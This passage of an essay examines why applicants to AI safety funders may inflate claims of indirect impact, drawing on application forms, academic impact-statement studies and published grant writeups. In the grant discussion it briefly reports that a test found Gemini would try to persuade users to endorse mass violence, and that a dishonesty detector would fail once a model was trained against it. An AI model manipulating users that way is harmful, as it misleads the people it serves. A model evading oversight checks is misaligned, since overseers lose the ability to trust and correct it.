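These incentives can change what people claim, what they work on, and who does the work. The effects are easy to confuse because each can leave a funder with many applicants who promise to help regulators.

The interpretability researcher might add a paragraph about regulators to her proposal without changing the project itself. If all applicants inflate their claims this way to about the same degree, the funder can discount the claims, and the main losses are the time spent writing and the candid applicants who miss out. We would need applicants' own accounts to learn how often they do this.

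She might instead spend six months turning her method into a tool an auditor could use. That is not inflation. Her claim about regulators may now be accurate, and incentives are meant to get people to do more useful work. But if the funder is wrong about what regulators need, the field loses six months of good science even though every application is honest.

Or she might change nothing, fail to get the grant and go to work on something else, while the money goes to a more optimistic applicant who sincerely believes his proposal. In the worked example, the face-value funder overestimates its indirect grantees by about 2.7 on average. If some of that error comes from the applicants' own optimism, the funder will gradually accumulate optimistic grantees, and asking them to be honest won't help because they already believe what they write.

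A researcher could separate the effects by making different comparisons. If the same person describes the same project differently to two funders, she is adjusting her claims. If projects themselves change after a funder announces a priority, applicants are adjusting their work. If successful applicants were already more optimistic than unsuccessful ones before they applied, the funder is selecting for optimism. An average over all applications would combine all three effects.

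### What restrains exaggeration

In a field as small as AI safety, the risk of a bad reputation should deter people from exaggerating claims that somebody can check. It should deter them less from exaggerating indirect impact. In the example, a direct applicant who habitually adds 1 stands out after one project, because 1 is twice the standard deviation of the funder's honest errors. An indirect applicant who does the same would stand out as clearly only after the funder had learned the true value of 16 of her projects, since averaging 16 results cuts the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 0.5. Few people run 16 projects, and funders hardly ever learn the true value of even one indirect project. In the meantime, people get funded because they have a reputation for impact, rather than a reputation for honesty.

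Repeated dealings help for a similar reason, if the applicant expects to apply again. An average indirect applicant gains about 14 percentage points by exaggerating to a funder who takes claims at face value, and each later honest application has about a 14 per cent chance of success. If she expects to apply five more times and the funder would reject every later application after catching her, exaggerating is to her advantage only if her risk of getting caught is below about one in five. On her last application, it is always to her advantage. This restraint is probably strongest for organisations that depend on renewals and weakest for one-off upskilling grants. Even with renewals, an applicant can be accurate about this year's milestones while exaggerating her impact in the 2030s, unless the funder finds a way to score long-range forecasts.

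References add information when the referees judge independently. Averaging four independent opinions, each as noisy as the funder's own estimate, would cut the error from 2 to 1 and raise the correct weight from 0.2 to 0.5. It would take 16 such opinions to make an indirect proposal as easy to judge as a direct one. If all four referees got their view of the project from the applicant, their references count as only one opinion. Referees can also have a stake in the decision, as when a mentor's claim to have trained good researchers depends on the student getting funded.

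A donor can learn from other funders, who may have already considered the same project and rejected it. Linch (2023), writing in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* as a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, warned donors that there is sometimes a reason why other grantmakers have passed over a well-known project. A donor who asks about that reason can avoid the purest form of the winner's curse, in which whoever overrates a project most ends up funding it. But if funders copy each other's refusals, one early mistake can leave a good project unfunded, and their agreement provides no further evidence about its quality.

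Evaluators can also ignore most of the claim and judge the person, as some funders of AI safety say they do. This removes much of the reward for an impressive theory of impact. It works best when the person has a record of finished work that an expert can read. It helps less when the record consists of earlier claims of indirect impact, because the evaluator is then relying on the same kind of exaggeration. Evaluators can judge a newcomer with no record only by how impressive she seems, and she has as much reason to exaggerate her own promise as her project's.

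## What impact questions on application forms do

Many applicants first encounter the incentive to exaggerate in a question on an application form. Before writing *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023), the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who runs small research projects, had applied to three funders of AI safety and related work. Two of them, Lightspeed Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund, asked "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" They also asked for the project's goal, how she would know if she had achieved it, and the path to impact. The third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked for her organisation's plan for improving humanity's long-term prospects.

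Van Nostrand usually wanted money for narrow projects. One offered nutrition tests to vegans in the effective altruism community. She thought it more likely to be useful than vague research on alignment strategy, but next to the impact question it felt "small and sad". She felt "an urge to make things up", and then she wanted to quit, because lying was bad and her true beliefs didn't seem like an acceptable answer.

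She thinks the impact question has several bad effects. It helps grifters, who can write whatever story a grantmaker wants to hear. It deters modest applicants, and a funder can't correct for the underconfidence of someone who never applies. It also puts off people who value a useful activity for its own sake. A friend of hers organised a community that others considered valuable to people working on existential risk, but the friend liked organising and felt bad about justifying it in those terms.

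Application forms can also lead people to propose more work than they want to do. While drafting an application to Lightspeed for money to review the literature on stimulants, Van Nostrand found herself adding a protocol that people could use to test medication on themselves. She didn't want to develop one, and she removed it before she applied. She blames questions about expansion for this more than the question about impact.

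The impact question favours applicants who know the judges. Van Nostrand got a grant after giving as her whole rationale that the project would improve "EA epistemics", meaning roughly how well effective altruists reason. She risked such a short answer only because she had a good idea of how the judges thought and Lightspeed had said it would ask follow-up questions if it had any. In the comments, she added that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for a project by another fairly well-connected applicant, whose application named an intermediate goal and left the fund to decide whether it mattered.

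Those two grants count at least partly against her complaint. The forms seemed to require a grand story, but evaluators twice funded a modest one. Some of the harm may come from applicants' mistaken beliefs about what funders want, and newcomers are the least likely to have a friend who can correct them. But the evidence is one applicant's testimony and a case she knew of, and she would be much less likely to hear about bare rationales that failed. She says she has no idea how representative she is.

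An honest, modest answer can also be inaccurate if it leaves out the route to impact that turns out to matter most. According to Van Nostrand, the nutrition project led many senior effective altruists to get tested and change their supplements, mostly on their own initiative after reading her post about iron. She hadn't known that iron would be the main issue, and even if she had, she would have felt uncomfortable writing that she planned to have impact by motivating others.

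### The forms in 2026

Two of the three forms are no longer in use. Lightspeed's team now runs a funding platform that its founder, Oliver Habryka, introduced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), with $15 million to $25 million expected in the first round. The application's four required sections cover what the applicant is working on, what she would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details, and none is a separate question about impact. Applicants can structure the first three answers however they like and edit them after submission. Van Nostrand is now one of the platform's evaluators. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed almost all its applications to the same platform, with the applicants' consent, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

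The Survival and Flourishing Fund still asks for a "plan for impact", and its 2026 rules require an organisation that submits several applications to give a distinct plan in each. One of its older forms, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, asked for the plan in one to three sentences and accepted a very short explanation. In March 2026 the fund stated that it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, though it may share applications with funders who want to evaluate the work later. An applicant who exaggerates in the plan therefore runs little risk that the fund will compare it with the results.

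Other forms focus on outputs. In one question in *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), OpenAI asked for milestones and deliverables, such as reports or datasets, from projects that would generally take six to twelve months. A funder can check whether a dataset exists, but has to guess whether anyone needs it if the applicant doesn't address that.

Applicants still have an incentive to inflate their impact when a form drops the impact question. Habryka writes that potential grantees are "incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively", and his evaluators still rank projects by how much they want to see them funded. An applicant with a grand story can tell it under "What are you working on?" The new form should mainly help applicants without such a story, who no longer have to fill a box that seems to require one. If it does, the platform should receive more applications for small and narrow projects.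 It plans to announce its first recommendations by 23 October 2026.

### What academics admit about impact statements

Research councils have asked this kind of question for much longer. By the mid-2010s, every application to a British research council had to include a section on the predicted impact of the research, and the Australian Research Council required a short statement too. Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* studied 50 academics at one research-intensive university in each country, across the arts and humanities, the social sciences, and the natural and physical sciences. The group included people who wrote these statements and people who reviewed them.

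The two researchers report in The Conversation that some interviewees called their predictions of impact "charades", "illusions" or "made up stories". The complaint was most common in subjects with less obvious uses, such as theoretical physics and literary theory, where many thought they had to embellish to get funded. One Australian professor described pressure from employers too, saying that academics too ethical to bend the rules would be in trouble with their head of department.

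People rarely gain by admitting that they mislead funders, so these admissions are good evidence that some academics inflate their claims. They are much weaker evidence of how many do, because senior staff at two elite universities may not be typical, and Chubb and Watermeyer refer to "several" and "many" interviewees in their summary without giving numbers. Interviews also can't show whether embellishment won anybody a grant, since an academic who embellished and got the money might have got it anyway.

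The results may carry over only partly to AI safety. Many people enter the field because of the good they expect it to do, while a literary theorist may never have thought about her work's effect on the economy until she had to describe it on a form. That should make AI safety applicants less likely to write things they don't believe, but it does less to prevent sincere overconfidence.

Watermeyer reported in *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'* (January 2020) that some academics had told him they auto-filled their impact statements or left them to specialist ghost-writers. Others complained that funders neither followed up the claims nor checked whether money set aside for impact was spent on it. Academics who did modest but steady public work felt that the system didn't value it, which resembles Van Nostrand's worry about modest applicants.

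Gaillard's *Promising Impact*, a 2026 conference paper, compares applications to the Dutch national research funder from before and after it required impact plans. This kind of comparison is better evidence of the requirement's effect than interviews would be. Gaillard argues that mandatory impact plans encourage applicants to present discovery as leading predictably to social benefit, and that this can produce systematic overpromising. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the change is unclear. Applicants' language was also probably changing anyway. If promises were already growing bolder every year, later applications would be bolder even if the requirement had no effect. A similar funder that never required impact plans would make a useful comparison.

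### How reviewers read the answers

Applicants benefit from exaggerating impact only if reviewers reward it. In *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals*, Ma, Luo and colleagues analysed reviewers' comments on impact in applications to Science Foundation Ireland's Investigators Programme. The reviewers favoured short-term, tangible benefits, especially commercial ones, and commented more concretely on applicants' planned steps than on their predicted outcomes. Ma reports that some reviewers in the 2016 round said they couldn't evaluate long-term impact at all because it depended on what the research found.

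Reviewers like these would be hard to impress with a grand narrative. They would prefer an interpretability researcher who promises an auditor a working tool next year to one who promises fewer catastrophes in the 2030s. This preference protects the funder from exaggerated claims about distant benefits, but it also biases reviews against work whose benefits really are distant. AI safety funders choose evaluators who care about distant benefits, so both effects are probably weaker in their reviews.

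The best evidence on how reviewers treat exaggeration comes from Norway. In slides published together with Bayley's *Adopting Healthier Approaches to Impact*, Gemma Derrick of the University of Bristol describes a study in two stages. She first analysed the language of impact sections in the social sciences and humanities from 2019, when the Research Council of Norway introduced them, and from 2022, with about 400 applications in each year. She distinguished three kinds of statement:

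- An "inspiration" evokes a large social concern without tying it to the project, as in a remark that ageing societies everywhere worry about elder care.
- A "promise" announces an impact without a plan for achieving it, for example that governments will be eager for the findings.
- A "qualifier" gives evidence that the applicant can deliver, such as a popular lecture series she has already run.

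Derrick found no significant difference in impact scores between the rhetorical models she compared. She then observed three panels, including one on nanotechnology and materials science. When panellists noticed hype, they trusted the proposal less and scored it lower. One panellist said, "This impact is crazy", and excessive name-dropping annoyed them. But proposals that failed to inspire them also lost credibility, and inspiration seemed to influence the discussion more than the first-stage scores had suggested. Derrick concludes that hype helps panels weigh benefit against risk and does not threaten the integrity of their decisions.

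Her observations support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Panels catch some exaggeration, which is evidence that evaluators discount inflated claims. But an observer can count only the hype that panellists remark on. If an inflated claim persuades everyone, nobody calls it crazy, and the observer can't distinguish it from a good proposal. To find out how much gets through, a researcher would need to know before the panel met which claims were inflated.

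UK Research and Innovation, the body that oversees Britain's research councils, announced in early 2020 that it would stop requiring separate impact statements. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela, in *Future impact*, quote its explanation that in most cases the information did not "enable us to make better funding decisions". It still expected applicants to consider impact, but within the main case for the research. This objection is different from Van Nostrand's. A funder could drop the statements for this reason even if they were entirely true, because writing and reading them is a waste of time if they don't help distinguish one proposal from another.

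Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela argue in an LSE Impact Blog article that the statements could be useful if reviewers read them differently. They want money to go to the proposals with the most compelling case for impact, not those with "the most eye-catching claims". Reviewers would check how the planned research makes the outcome more likely. When assessing the interpretability researcher, they would ignore how bad the catastrophe would be and ask whether she has spoken to an auditor. This is good advice, but it asks more of reviewers, and some in Ireland said they couldn't judge long-term impact.

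### Promotional language and success

Applicants for medical research grants use more promotional language than they used to. Wilcox's *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications* reports on a study of abstracts from projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. On average, 130 promotional adjectives were nearly 15 times as common in 2020 as in 1985, an increase of 1,378 per cent. Words that stress the importance and novelty of the research increased especially sharply, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Promotional "hype" language has increased substantially in NIH grant applications*.

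This doesn't show that hype helps people get grants. All the abstracts came from successful applications, and if the rejected ones used just as many of these adjectives, the words made no difference. The trend could also have other causes. A later study led by the University of Tsukuba compared grant abstracts with papers from the same projects, and Medical Xpress' *Increasing levels of 'hype' language in grant applications and publications* (2023) describes hype as rising in both, so scientists may simply write this way now. Or they may be copying the funder, whose notices to applicants contain more hype than before. Thompson Grants' *Hype is All the Rage in Grant Applications* relays the suggestion that regulators "planted the seeds".

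If funded applications contained more hype than rejected ones, that would not show that the hype helped. A project that really is novel deserves to be called novel, and experienced applicants may both write more confidently and have better records. To measure the effect of the wording, a funder could take proposals it had already received, prepare a plain and a promotional version of each with the applicants' permission, and show the two versions to different reviewers. Any consistent difference in scores would be due to the wording. An AI safety funder could run the same test on theories of impact, with one version ending at the auditor's tool and the other continuing to the averted catastrophe.

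### Why funders ask anyway

A research council that stops asking about impact can still choose proposals on scientific merit. A funder whose purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk can't choose on merit alone, because plenty of excellent science has nothing to do with that risk. It has to consider impact too, and applicants may know things it doesn't, such as whether an auditor has asked for their tool. If the funder doesn't ask them, evaluators will rely on their own guesses, which will probably favor people and projects they already know.

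The question can also help the applicant. One commenter on Van Nostrand's post argued that by estimating impact honestly, she might conclude that a project doesn't suit this kind of fund and apply elsewhere. The same commenter thought that pressure to inflate exists wherever people compete for grants, and that careful reviewers counteract it. Van Nostrand partly agrees. She wrote that nudges to think about scale had been good for her, since she is probably "too much of a dilettante" without them, but that outright demands had been bad for her. She thinks the large rewards in money and status pushed her to fake a vision and slowed her down.

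Van Nostrand proposed several changes to how application forms ask about impact. She described them as a few hours' brainstorming by someone who had never made grants.

One proposal is to ask "why do you want to do this?" separately from how the project will reduce existential risk. An interpretability researcher could then say that she likes her problem, instead of presenting that motive as a forecast of impact. However, the new question would also have a preferred answer. Van Nostrand worries that people would invent a story about how much they love their project. They might also hide some of their enthusiasm, in case the funder concludes that they would do the work unpaid. A funder could reduce that problem by promising not to use the answer in its decision, but then it would have little reason to ask.

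Another proposal is to publish a list of intermediate goals that applicants can take as given, such as making researchers on existential risk more productive. The applicant would argue that her project achieves the goal, and the funder would decide what the goal is worth. This seems the most promising of the changes because it limits how much an applicant's optimism can inflate the estimate. When the applicant estimated all five steps of the interpretability chain, using 90 per cent for each step instead of 70 per cent multiplied the result by three and a half. If she has to argue only for the first two steps, that her method works on larger models and that someone turns it into an auditor's tool, the same optimism multiplies the result by less than 1.7. The funder then applies one estimate of the last three steps to every project that aims at an auditing tool, so an applicant can't gain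 an advantage by being more optimistic about legislators.

If the funder's estimate is wrong, it will be wrong for all of those projects at once. Applicants could also satisfy the wording of a goal while missing its purpose. Van Nostrand would therefore keep "increase awareness" and "grow the movement" off the list, because growth is useful only when somebody knows what the new people are supposed to do. She would also let applicants propose their own goals. Otherwise everyone would describe their work as whatever is on the list, which is also the drawback of listing priority research areas.

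For exploratory research, Ma recommends that funders judge impact statements on the planned activities, existing partners and institutional support, not the eventual benefit. Ma followed this with a framework of achievable impacts in *Planning for Impact* (2022), based on case studies from Britain's 2014 assessment of university research. But Bayley points out that such case studies show neat, successful pathways and leave out the dead ends, so applicants who model their plans on them may still be too optimistic.

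Van Nostrand would also let applicants compare their projects with ones the funder has already supported. She has no idea how much a grant of a given size would improve humanity's chance of survival, but she often finds it easy to say that one project is twice as good as another. Any steps the projects share also cancel out, so if both depend on regulators requiring audits, the applicant doesn't need to estimate the chance that they will.

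Asking applicants to compare their projects with last year's grants doesn't remove the reason to exaggerate, and applicants may know little about those grants. But it does make exaggeration easier to see in the aggregate. If half of all applicants rank their projects in the top tenth of last year's grants, either this year's applicants are unusually strong or most of those rankings are inflated. The funder can notice this without waiting for the projects' results, though it won't know which applicants to discount. A later suggestion, to ask for outcomes at several percentiles, is useful mainly if somebody scores the answers.

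The easiest change may be to promise follow-up questions, as Lightspeed did. That promise helped Van Nostrand by letting her write that a project was good because it would lead to some result, and leave the evaluators to ask why the result was good if they disagreed. A fund with thousands of applications can't question everyone, but it only needs to ask when the answer might change its decision. It would also have to explain on the form that it may ask follow-up questions, since the applicants who most need to know this are those who have never met an evaluator.

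## What funders' published reasons show

A grant writeup, in which a funder publicly explains why it made a grant, is some evidence of which reasons persuade that funder. The Long-Term Future Fund wrote many. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 16 months from January 2022, during which the fund paid out 327 grants worth about $12.2 million, and explains 15 grants at some length. A few of the 15 have little to do with AI, because the fund supported any work that might improve the long-term future.

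The managers repeatedly volunteered doubts about grants they had just made while they were trying to raise at least $10 million from donors. Some donors may like candour, but a manager who admits that a grant might be weak is probably not doing so to make the fund look good.

### Five grants

In February 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Linch Zhang, who evaluated the proposal, thought it well worth the price to get three engineers of roughly Google quality working on effective altruism projects. He also thought the movement lacked cohesive software teams. Those two reasons were enough for him, and he wrote that the grant was not, at the time, an investment in prediction markets. The grant therefore did not depend on any claim that the site would improve the world's decisions.

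By June 2023 Zhang thought the team was doing at least as well as he had expected, but he had "grown more confused about the total impact or value" of the grant, partly because the fund's money had become scarcer. One founder, Austin Chen, started Manifund that year, and donors gave about $7 million through it in the first ten months of 2026, according to Manifund. Manifund may matter more than the betting site, and Zhang's original reasons don't mention it. A grant made on the strength of the people can have results that no theory of impact predicts, although Chen might have started Manifund without the grant.

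The largest of the five grants was $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research on interpretability and shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI's values. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research. He still thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, because Turner had done high-quality work and had found more in these directions than Habryka expected. Habryka argued that rewarding someone who shows a funder to be partly wrong is more important than rewarding work whose effects the funder is already sure of. An applicant can't easily get that kind of approval by exaggerating, because it depends on finished work that an expert can read.

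Habryka's one regret about Turner's earlier theorems on why AI systems might seek power was that their very formal presentation had led people to overestimate the strength of the results. He had often seen this in academic work that people did partly to "legitimize the field". In such cases, trying to build the field ends up making a direct result seem stronger than it is, even if every theorem is correct.

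Habryka knew much less about the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years. He had engaged relatively little with her mathematical research agenda and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on positive references and on her online comments, which suggested a deep understanding of the alignment problem. His theory of impact was that her work would expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence and so help other researchers choose between approaches. But he added that he was deferring to others and did not particularly trust his own predictions. The case for the grant therefore depended heavily on the referees. If they understood the mathematics and judged it separately, they gave him information he couldn't have worked out himself. He didn't name them, so readers can't tell whether their opinions were independent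 of each other.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked for $72,827 to run a two-day workshop in Japan for about 40 people, half alignment researchers from Britain and the United States and half AI researchers. Caleb Parikh found the theory of impact fairly straightforward, since talented people might move into safety work or start collaborating with those already in it. However, he had concerns about Conjecture's leadership and about increasing its influence, and he couldn't tell whether the workshop would happen without the grant. An organisation with flexible funds has a reason to show funders its most attractive project, even one it would have paid for itself. The grant then frees up money for something less valuable that the funder never saw. Given these concerns, Parikh estimated that the grant was about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been, though he didn't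 claim that this figure was very reliable.

The fund approved the workshop anyway. If Parikh held it to the usual standard, it must have looked at least four times as good as the weakest acceptable grant before he discounted it. Part of the pitch didn't persuade him, but the field-building case was still strong enough to justify the grant. He hadn't yet reviewed the results when he wrote. Conjecture, the grantee, had told him that some Japanese attendees were thinking of founding an alignment organisation, which is another claim of indirect impact.

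The smallest grant, $22,000, supported meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Habryka wanted a wider range of communities to work on problems he considered important for the future, and these groups seemed good candidates. But many of them don't aim to affect the long-term future, and he did not want the grantee to adopt this indirect reason for the grant. He thought that pushing the groups towards such an aim would probably do more harm than good, in part by creating "incentives for deception", because the funder would be paying organisers to produce talent for its own priorities while members came to learn interesting things and meet people like themselves. Habryka remained confused about how a fund like his should treat such groups, and made the grant mainly because it was small.

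### Output, person, field-building and policy

All 15 longer writeups can be sorted by their main reason. Output reasons concern what the work will produce, and person reasons concern the ability of the person doing it. Field-building and policy reasons are the indirect rationales already described.

| Main reason | Writeups | Total | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | $262,000 | Two interpretability projects, an AI safety podcast, a workshop on AI consciousness, a decision theory retreat |
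| Person | 4 | $715,000 | Manifold, Turner, Kosoy, an interpretability start-up |
| Field-building | 4 | $465,000 | MATS, the Conjecture workshop, a retreat for contest winners, Astral Codex Ten meetups |
| Policy | 2 | $169,000 | Palisade Research, advice on US rules for prediction markets |

This sorting is rough, because most writeups give several reasons and another reader would classify some of the grants differently. The podcast, for instance, could count as field-building, since it helps AI safety only through its listeners. Still, six of the 15 grants rest mainly on field-building or policy, so the managers did accept indirect reasons. Grants made mainly because of the person account for 44 per cent of the money. For these, a manager can skip most of the theory of impact, because he only has to believe that the person will do something worthwhile.

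The managers often wrote the theory of impact themselves. One team asked for $167,480 to study how to detect dishonesty in AI systems, but its application was not very specific. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated it, thought the technique would contribute little to a full solution because it would fail once a company trained a model against the detector. He thought it might still warn people that a system was dangerous and help them push for a halt before it was too late. Larsen's case for this output grant therefore included his own claim about how it might affect other people's later decisions. He also had strong references for the team.

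Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, approved $23,544 for the podcast. The applicant had included survey data on how people rated it against other resources, but Bergal didn't look at the data closely because she already leaned towards funding him. This was reasonable, since she had listened to several episodes and liked them. But a manager who decides this way doesn't reward applicants for collecting evidence any more than for exaggerating.

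When Parikh assessed a policy-related project, he seems to have worried less about whether its benefits were exaggerated than about whether it might do harm. He approved $98,000 for Palisade Research, which planned to demonstrate what AI systems could do in cyberattacks, in the hope that the public and decision-makers would then support slowing AI down. Parikh is generally sceptical of people who enter policy work without first holding lower-stakes jobs in similar areas, but the founder reassured him by making plans with more experienced policy professionals.

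Most of the other grants appear only as one-line summaries, some of which describe grand ambitions. One grant, larger than Turner's, was $234,121 to try out a London organisation "aiming to 10x the number of AI safety researchers". Readers can't tell whether this ambition persuaded the fund or whether the fund liked the founder and ignored the ambition.

### Estimates and acceptance rates

The managers rarely wrote out a calculation. One guessed that they made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. Another had made such estimates for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers or websites, and applied rough rules to individual cases. A third usually compared a proposal with grants that only just deserved funding, asking whether the same money would do more good spent on several of those. Van Nostrand's suggestion that applicants compare their projects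 with earlier grants would fit this method well.

If the manager never multiplies probabilities, an applicant can't introduce an inflated one into the calculation. But her optimism can still affect his general impression of the project, and then nobody can identify the step where it did.

Over the 16 months the fund accepted 50.0 per cent of the applications it considered in full, or 37.4 per cent of all applications, including those it rejected at first glance. These figures mix two standards because the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when less money became available for this kind of work. Bergal calculated from the managers' numerical ratings that the new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the earlier 2022 grants. The next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covered May 2023 to March 2024. In that period the fund accepted 159 of the 672 applications it considered in full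 (23.7 per cent), or 19.3 per cent of all 825 applications. The bar rose further until about September 2023 and then returned to roughly its early 2023 level.

A higher bar does not by itself protect a funder from inflated claims. In the earlier invented example, direct and indirect proposals were equally good, but the indirect ones were four times as hard to estimate. If that funder took estimates at face value, lowering its acceptance rate from 37.4 to 19.3 per cent would raise the indirect proposals' share of grants from about 55 to 71 per cent. If it discounted the estimates properly, the same change would reduce their share from about 45 to 29 per cent. Classifying the grants listed in the two reports would show which way the real share moved. The result would only be suggestive, because the mix of applications may have changed and the fund also became stricter about interpretability,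 which other funders had begun to support.

The second report describes a split decision on a $99,330 request from Alignment Ecosystem Development, which had worked on about 15 websites and other projects for people entering the field. The main evaluator strongly favoured the grant, while two other managers who studied it closely were unconvinced. Habryka was not particularly enthusiastic about any one of the projects, but he had heard of many people benefiting from the group's help and believed that good infrastructure often helps in diffuse ways that are hard to document. That may well be true, but a supporter could say the same of almost any infrastructure project with few demonstrated results. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

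The fund generally leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. Zhang defends this by arguing that strong individual excitement is a more reliable guide to the occasional great success than consensus is. But the fund then relies on the highest of several noisy estimates, like the decision-maker Smith and Winkler describe, and the errors in those estimates are probably largest for projects with indirect benefits.

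Funders can also give less weight to doubts about a project's direct value when they have an indirect reason to fund it. Some managers were sceptical of the research that Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student, proposed to do with a $40,680 grant, but they didn't treat this as critical because they were paying to develop his skills and career.

### Reasons published since 2025

The Long-Term Future Fund published no further narrative reports before it closed, and by Manifund's count it made only 20 grants in 2025. Its successor promised representative writeups in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, but none had appeared by 1 November 2026. Lightcone Commons had not published the results of its first round by then either.

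Manifund has published more than either of them. It gives budgets to people called regrantors, who spend them as they see fit and usually post a comment explaining why. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, worth about $2 million, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. In their comments, regrantors rely heavily on person reasons. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to Lyptus, a research group in Sydney, wrote that its founder seemed to be among the most competent people he knew of in the area, and that his colleagues had heavily influenced this view. Richard Ngo gave a field-building reason for his $100,000 grant to Apart Research. He thought it had done well at fostering a culture of hands-on experimentation, which he considered probably the best form of outreach.

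Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, raised the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had suggested several areas of safety research that he and his collaborators had not considered or prioritised. Because Perez says the work influenced his own research, his account is better evidence of indirect impact than an applicant's forecast, although it covers only him and his collaborators. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 and had asked Forethought to apply. When he supported a blogging fellowship, he remarked that other funders had missed it, so he did not need to worry that they had seen a flaw and declined to fund it. At least some regrantors evidently consider the winner's curse.

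Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has given a reason for a policy grant that includes an intermediate step outsiders could check. It granted $500,000 to a team at the research group FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for use by the European Union's AI Office. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is more evidence than most policy claims have, because a company changed a model after an earlier test, but it doesn't show that regulators will use the new tests.

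Some recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund write about their choices in their own names. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, described the organisations he liked after serving as a recommender in 2024 and 2025. He warned that nobody would have had time to seriously investigate all the promising applications, and that he had to rely heavily on heuristics. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, told prospective applicants that what gets money "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities", meaning Jaan Tallinn's, and went through them. Applicants may relabel their projects to fit any list of priorities, and a recommender who is short of time will find that harder to notice.

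Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder, but according to Manifund, its grants database omits its $160 million grant to Resolution, an AI safety organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Some reasons are written down but not shared with everyone. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page offers potential donors of more than $100,000 a report on the fund's grants.

### What the writeups leave out

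The most serious gap is that rejected applications are missing, as they were from the study of hype in medical research grants. Even if many grantees promised to influence policy, rejected applicants may have promised it just as often.

In the first report, 52 grantees, who had received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. In the second, 13 did so and another 25 asked for anonymity. People who work near governments or AI companies probably have more reason to want privacy than podcasters do, so the public writeups may understate how often policy reasons persuade the fund.

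Other potential grants were never judged on their merits. Parikh, who led the fund at the end, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the legal and practical constraints of the charity that housed the fund had come to shape what he would consider. Policy-adjacent work was among the kinds these constraints made difficult.

The published explanations also cover only a selection of grants. The managers wrote at length about 15 grants in the first report. For the second, Zhang chose seven that he and his colleagues found interesting, hoping to help donors decide whether to give. He wrote these up himself, although other managers had led most of the investigations. By then he often knew how the projects had gone, which probably affected how he described the original reasons for funding them.

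Funders can inflate claims too, and the second report came close to doing so. The fund had supported independent researchers who used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable patterns inside a model. Zhang described this work and similar work at Anthropic as among the most meaningful advances of 2023 in AI safety and interpretability. When he circulated a draft, a senior figure in the field objected strongly that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to make the technique worth extending. Zhang said he lacked the expertise to settle this and published the objection next to his own view.

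Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is less cautious. It argues that, because a few great successes justify this kind of giving, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its leading example is $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. One large enough success can outweigh many failures, but the evidence of success here is that another funder was willing to spend a lot of money. That shows Timaeus and its partners were persuasive. It doesn't show whether they have made AI safer, or how much of the credit belongs to the first $143,000.

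The basic facts about a grant can be unclear. The 2023 report lists a $71,000 grant for "consultation and recommendations" on American rules for prediction markets and, elsewhere, $138,000 for the same person to "lobby the CFTC", the federal agency that regulates them. These may be two grants or two versions of one. The difference between advice and lobbying matters when classifying funders' reasons.

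### Reading accepted and rejected applications together

To find out whether inflated claims help applicants, a researcher would have to study rejected applications as well as accepted ones. She would collect every application from a given period and remove the names and outcomes. Two people who know the field would separately score how much indirect impact each application claims, how certain it sounds, and how much evidence it offers. They would also score the quality of the proposed work and the applicant's record. Claims much stronger than the evidence supports would count as inflated. The researcher would then compare applications of similar quality to see whether those with inflated claims win grants more often.

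If applications with inflated claims of indirect impact did better than others, the funder is probably rewarding inflation. If they did equally well, evaluators are disregarding the claims, and if they did worse, evaluators are penalizing them. The results might differ between field-building and policy, or between newcomers and people the managers already know, so a researcher should report these groups separately.

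Another difficulty is that managers know things that are not on the application form. If applicants who make bold claims also tend to have better references, they will win more grants even if nobody believes the claims. The researcher would therefore need the references, and the notes and ratings that managers wrote before they decided. She would also need to know why each application failed, because some rejections have nothing to do with how applicants described their impact. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), which covers a different programme, reported 42 grants from 654 applications and explained that many good ideas had lost out because of conflicts of interest, lack of money or lack of time to evaluate them.

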